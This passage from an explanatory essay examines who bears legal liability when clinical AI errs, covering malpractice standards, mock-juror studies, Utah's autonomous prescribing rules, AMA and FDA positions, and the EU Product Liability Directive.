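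In most negligence cases, a patient has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician, and caused harm by doing so. Using AI doesn't change this test. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert or follows a wrong one can be found negligent, but only if the decision fell below that standard.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) point out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the legally safest course for a US doctor is usually to follow standard care, whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who ignores an AI's correct suggestion of an unusual dose has still followed accepted practice. This encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. The incentive could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it might then count as negligence.

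Experiments with mock jurors suggest how ordinary people would judge these decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting advice to give an unusual dose.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published a study closer to the CT example. They told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what participants heard about AI. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

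| What participants heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, plus how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, plus how often its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI. Making the same mistake as the AI did little to protect the radiologist unless participants knew how rarely the AI missed something. Telling participants the AI's false-alarm rate helped the radiologist a lot in the bleed case but only a little in the cancer case.

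A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping its own figures on the tool's false alerts. If a radiologist dismisses 760 false alerts and one correct alert in a year, a jury that hears only about the correct one may think it was reckless to ignore the software. The experiments are only a rough guide to real trials, in which jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

Fear of liability may also lead radiologists to order another scan after every alert. This might catch a few more bleeds, but it would make their judgment less useful as a check.

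### The reviewer as a place to put blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In medicine, the charge is that a manufacturer can describe its product as advice, leave the decision to a clinician who has no time to check that advice, and point to the clinician's signature after an accident.

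US product liability law can strengthen this incentive. In most states, a manufacturer of prescription products can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. A clear warning to the radiologist may therefore protect the manufacturer from some claims even if radiologists rarely manage to act on it.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to every reviewer. A specialist who has the full scan, enough time and the authority to overrule the software can reasonably be held responsible for a careless reading. It is much harder to justify blaming a doctor who had 72 seconds to approve a decision, or one who couldn't have known that the model had changed the night before.

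Utah's contract is an extreme case because some renewals may carry the name of a prescriber who had no contact with the patient. The state agreed not to discipline such prescribers merely for lending their name and relying on the AI, as long as the other terms are met. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must protect the state agencies from claims arising from its work. This protection from discipline seems fair to the doctor, but it also confirms that the doctor's name on the prescription is not evidence of a medical check.

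Utah is now considering more general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law from 24 November. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it, and the draft lists five practices that don't qualify. Companies offering clinical AI would be liable as healthcare providers, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is asking for comments.

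### Who should answer for the product

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, wants the law to divide liability appropriately and limit physicians' liability for AI errors. Since 2019 its policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. The maker of the diabetic-eye test accepts this responsibility when clinics use the test as labelled.

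The AMA would also prefer fewer autonomous systems. It announced that delegates at its 2026 annual meeting had adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes one policy under which physicians would direct the use of AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management, and the tools would be subject to rules on liability. These aims are in some tension, because the more firmly physicians insist on making the final decision, the harder it becomes to argue that they should not be liable for it.

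According to Vaidya, provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is good for errors built into the product, since a developer can test a model on 10,000 cases and a family doctor can't. It is less persuasive when a hospital changes the alert threshold, ignores an exclusion in the instructions or leaves one radiologist with 200 unread scans.

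Industry emphasises the other safeguards around a product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that the amount of evidence a manufacturer has to provide should depend partly on whether meaningful human oversight is available. But if a manufacturer can submit less evidence because a clinician will check the output, part of the burden moves to the clinician.

The FDA can't settle who is liable on its own, because it can require evidence, labelling and monitoring, but state law governs most malpractice claims. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel disagreed about whether accountability for generative AI was the agency's business, and that some assigned it to manufacturers or health systems. Responsibility for monitoring is just as unclear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well,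 but that in her experience they don't always do so.

Contracts can fill some of the gap. A hospital buying the CT tool could require the manufacturer to pay for harm caused by software faults and unannounced updates, while accepting responsibility for its own staffing and settings. Both sides would need logs to prove which had failed. Small hospitals may be unable to get such terms, which is one reason to put them in law.

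### The European Product Liability Directive

The EU is making it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

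For an AI system, this could be nearly impossible without the manufacturer's records. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

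A clinician's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. Suppose a faulty update makes the CT tool miss a bleed, and a tired radiologist misses it too. The patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. This weakens the manufacturer's incentive to rely on the radiologist's review to avoid liability. The developer of a language model inside the product can also be liable if the model was the defective component.

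A wrong output does not always prove a defect, because the CT tool may miss a bleed and still perform as well as people are entitled to expect. National law still largely governs claims against hospitals and clinicians for careless treatment. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The directive may still matter a great deal for human oversight. Courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a manufacturer's own tests show that radiologists catch only a fifth of the tool's errors, a patient's lawyer could ask why the manufacturer relied on radiologists to catch them.
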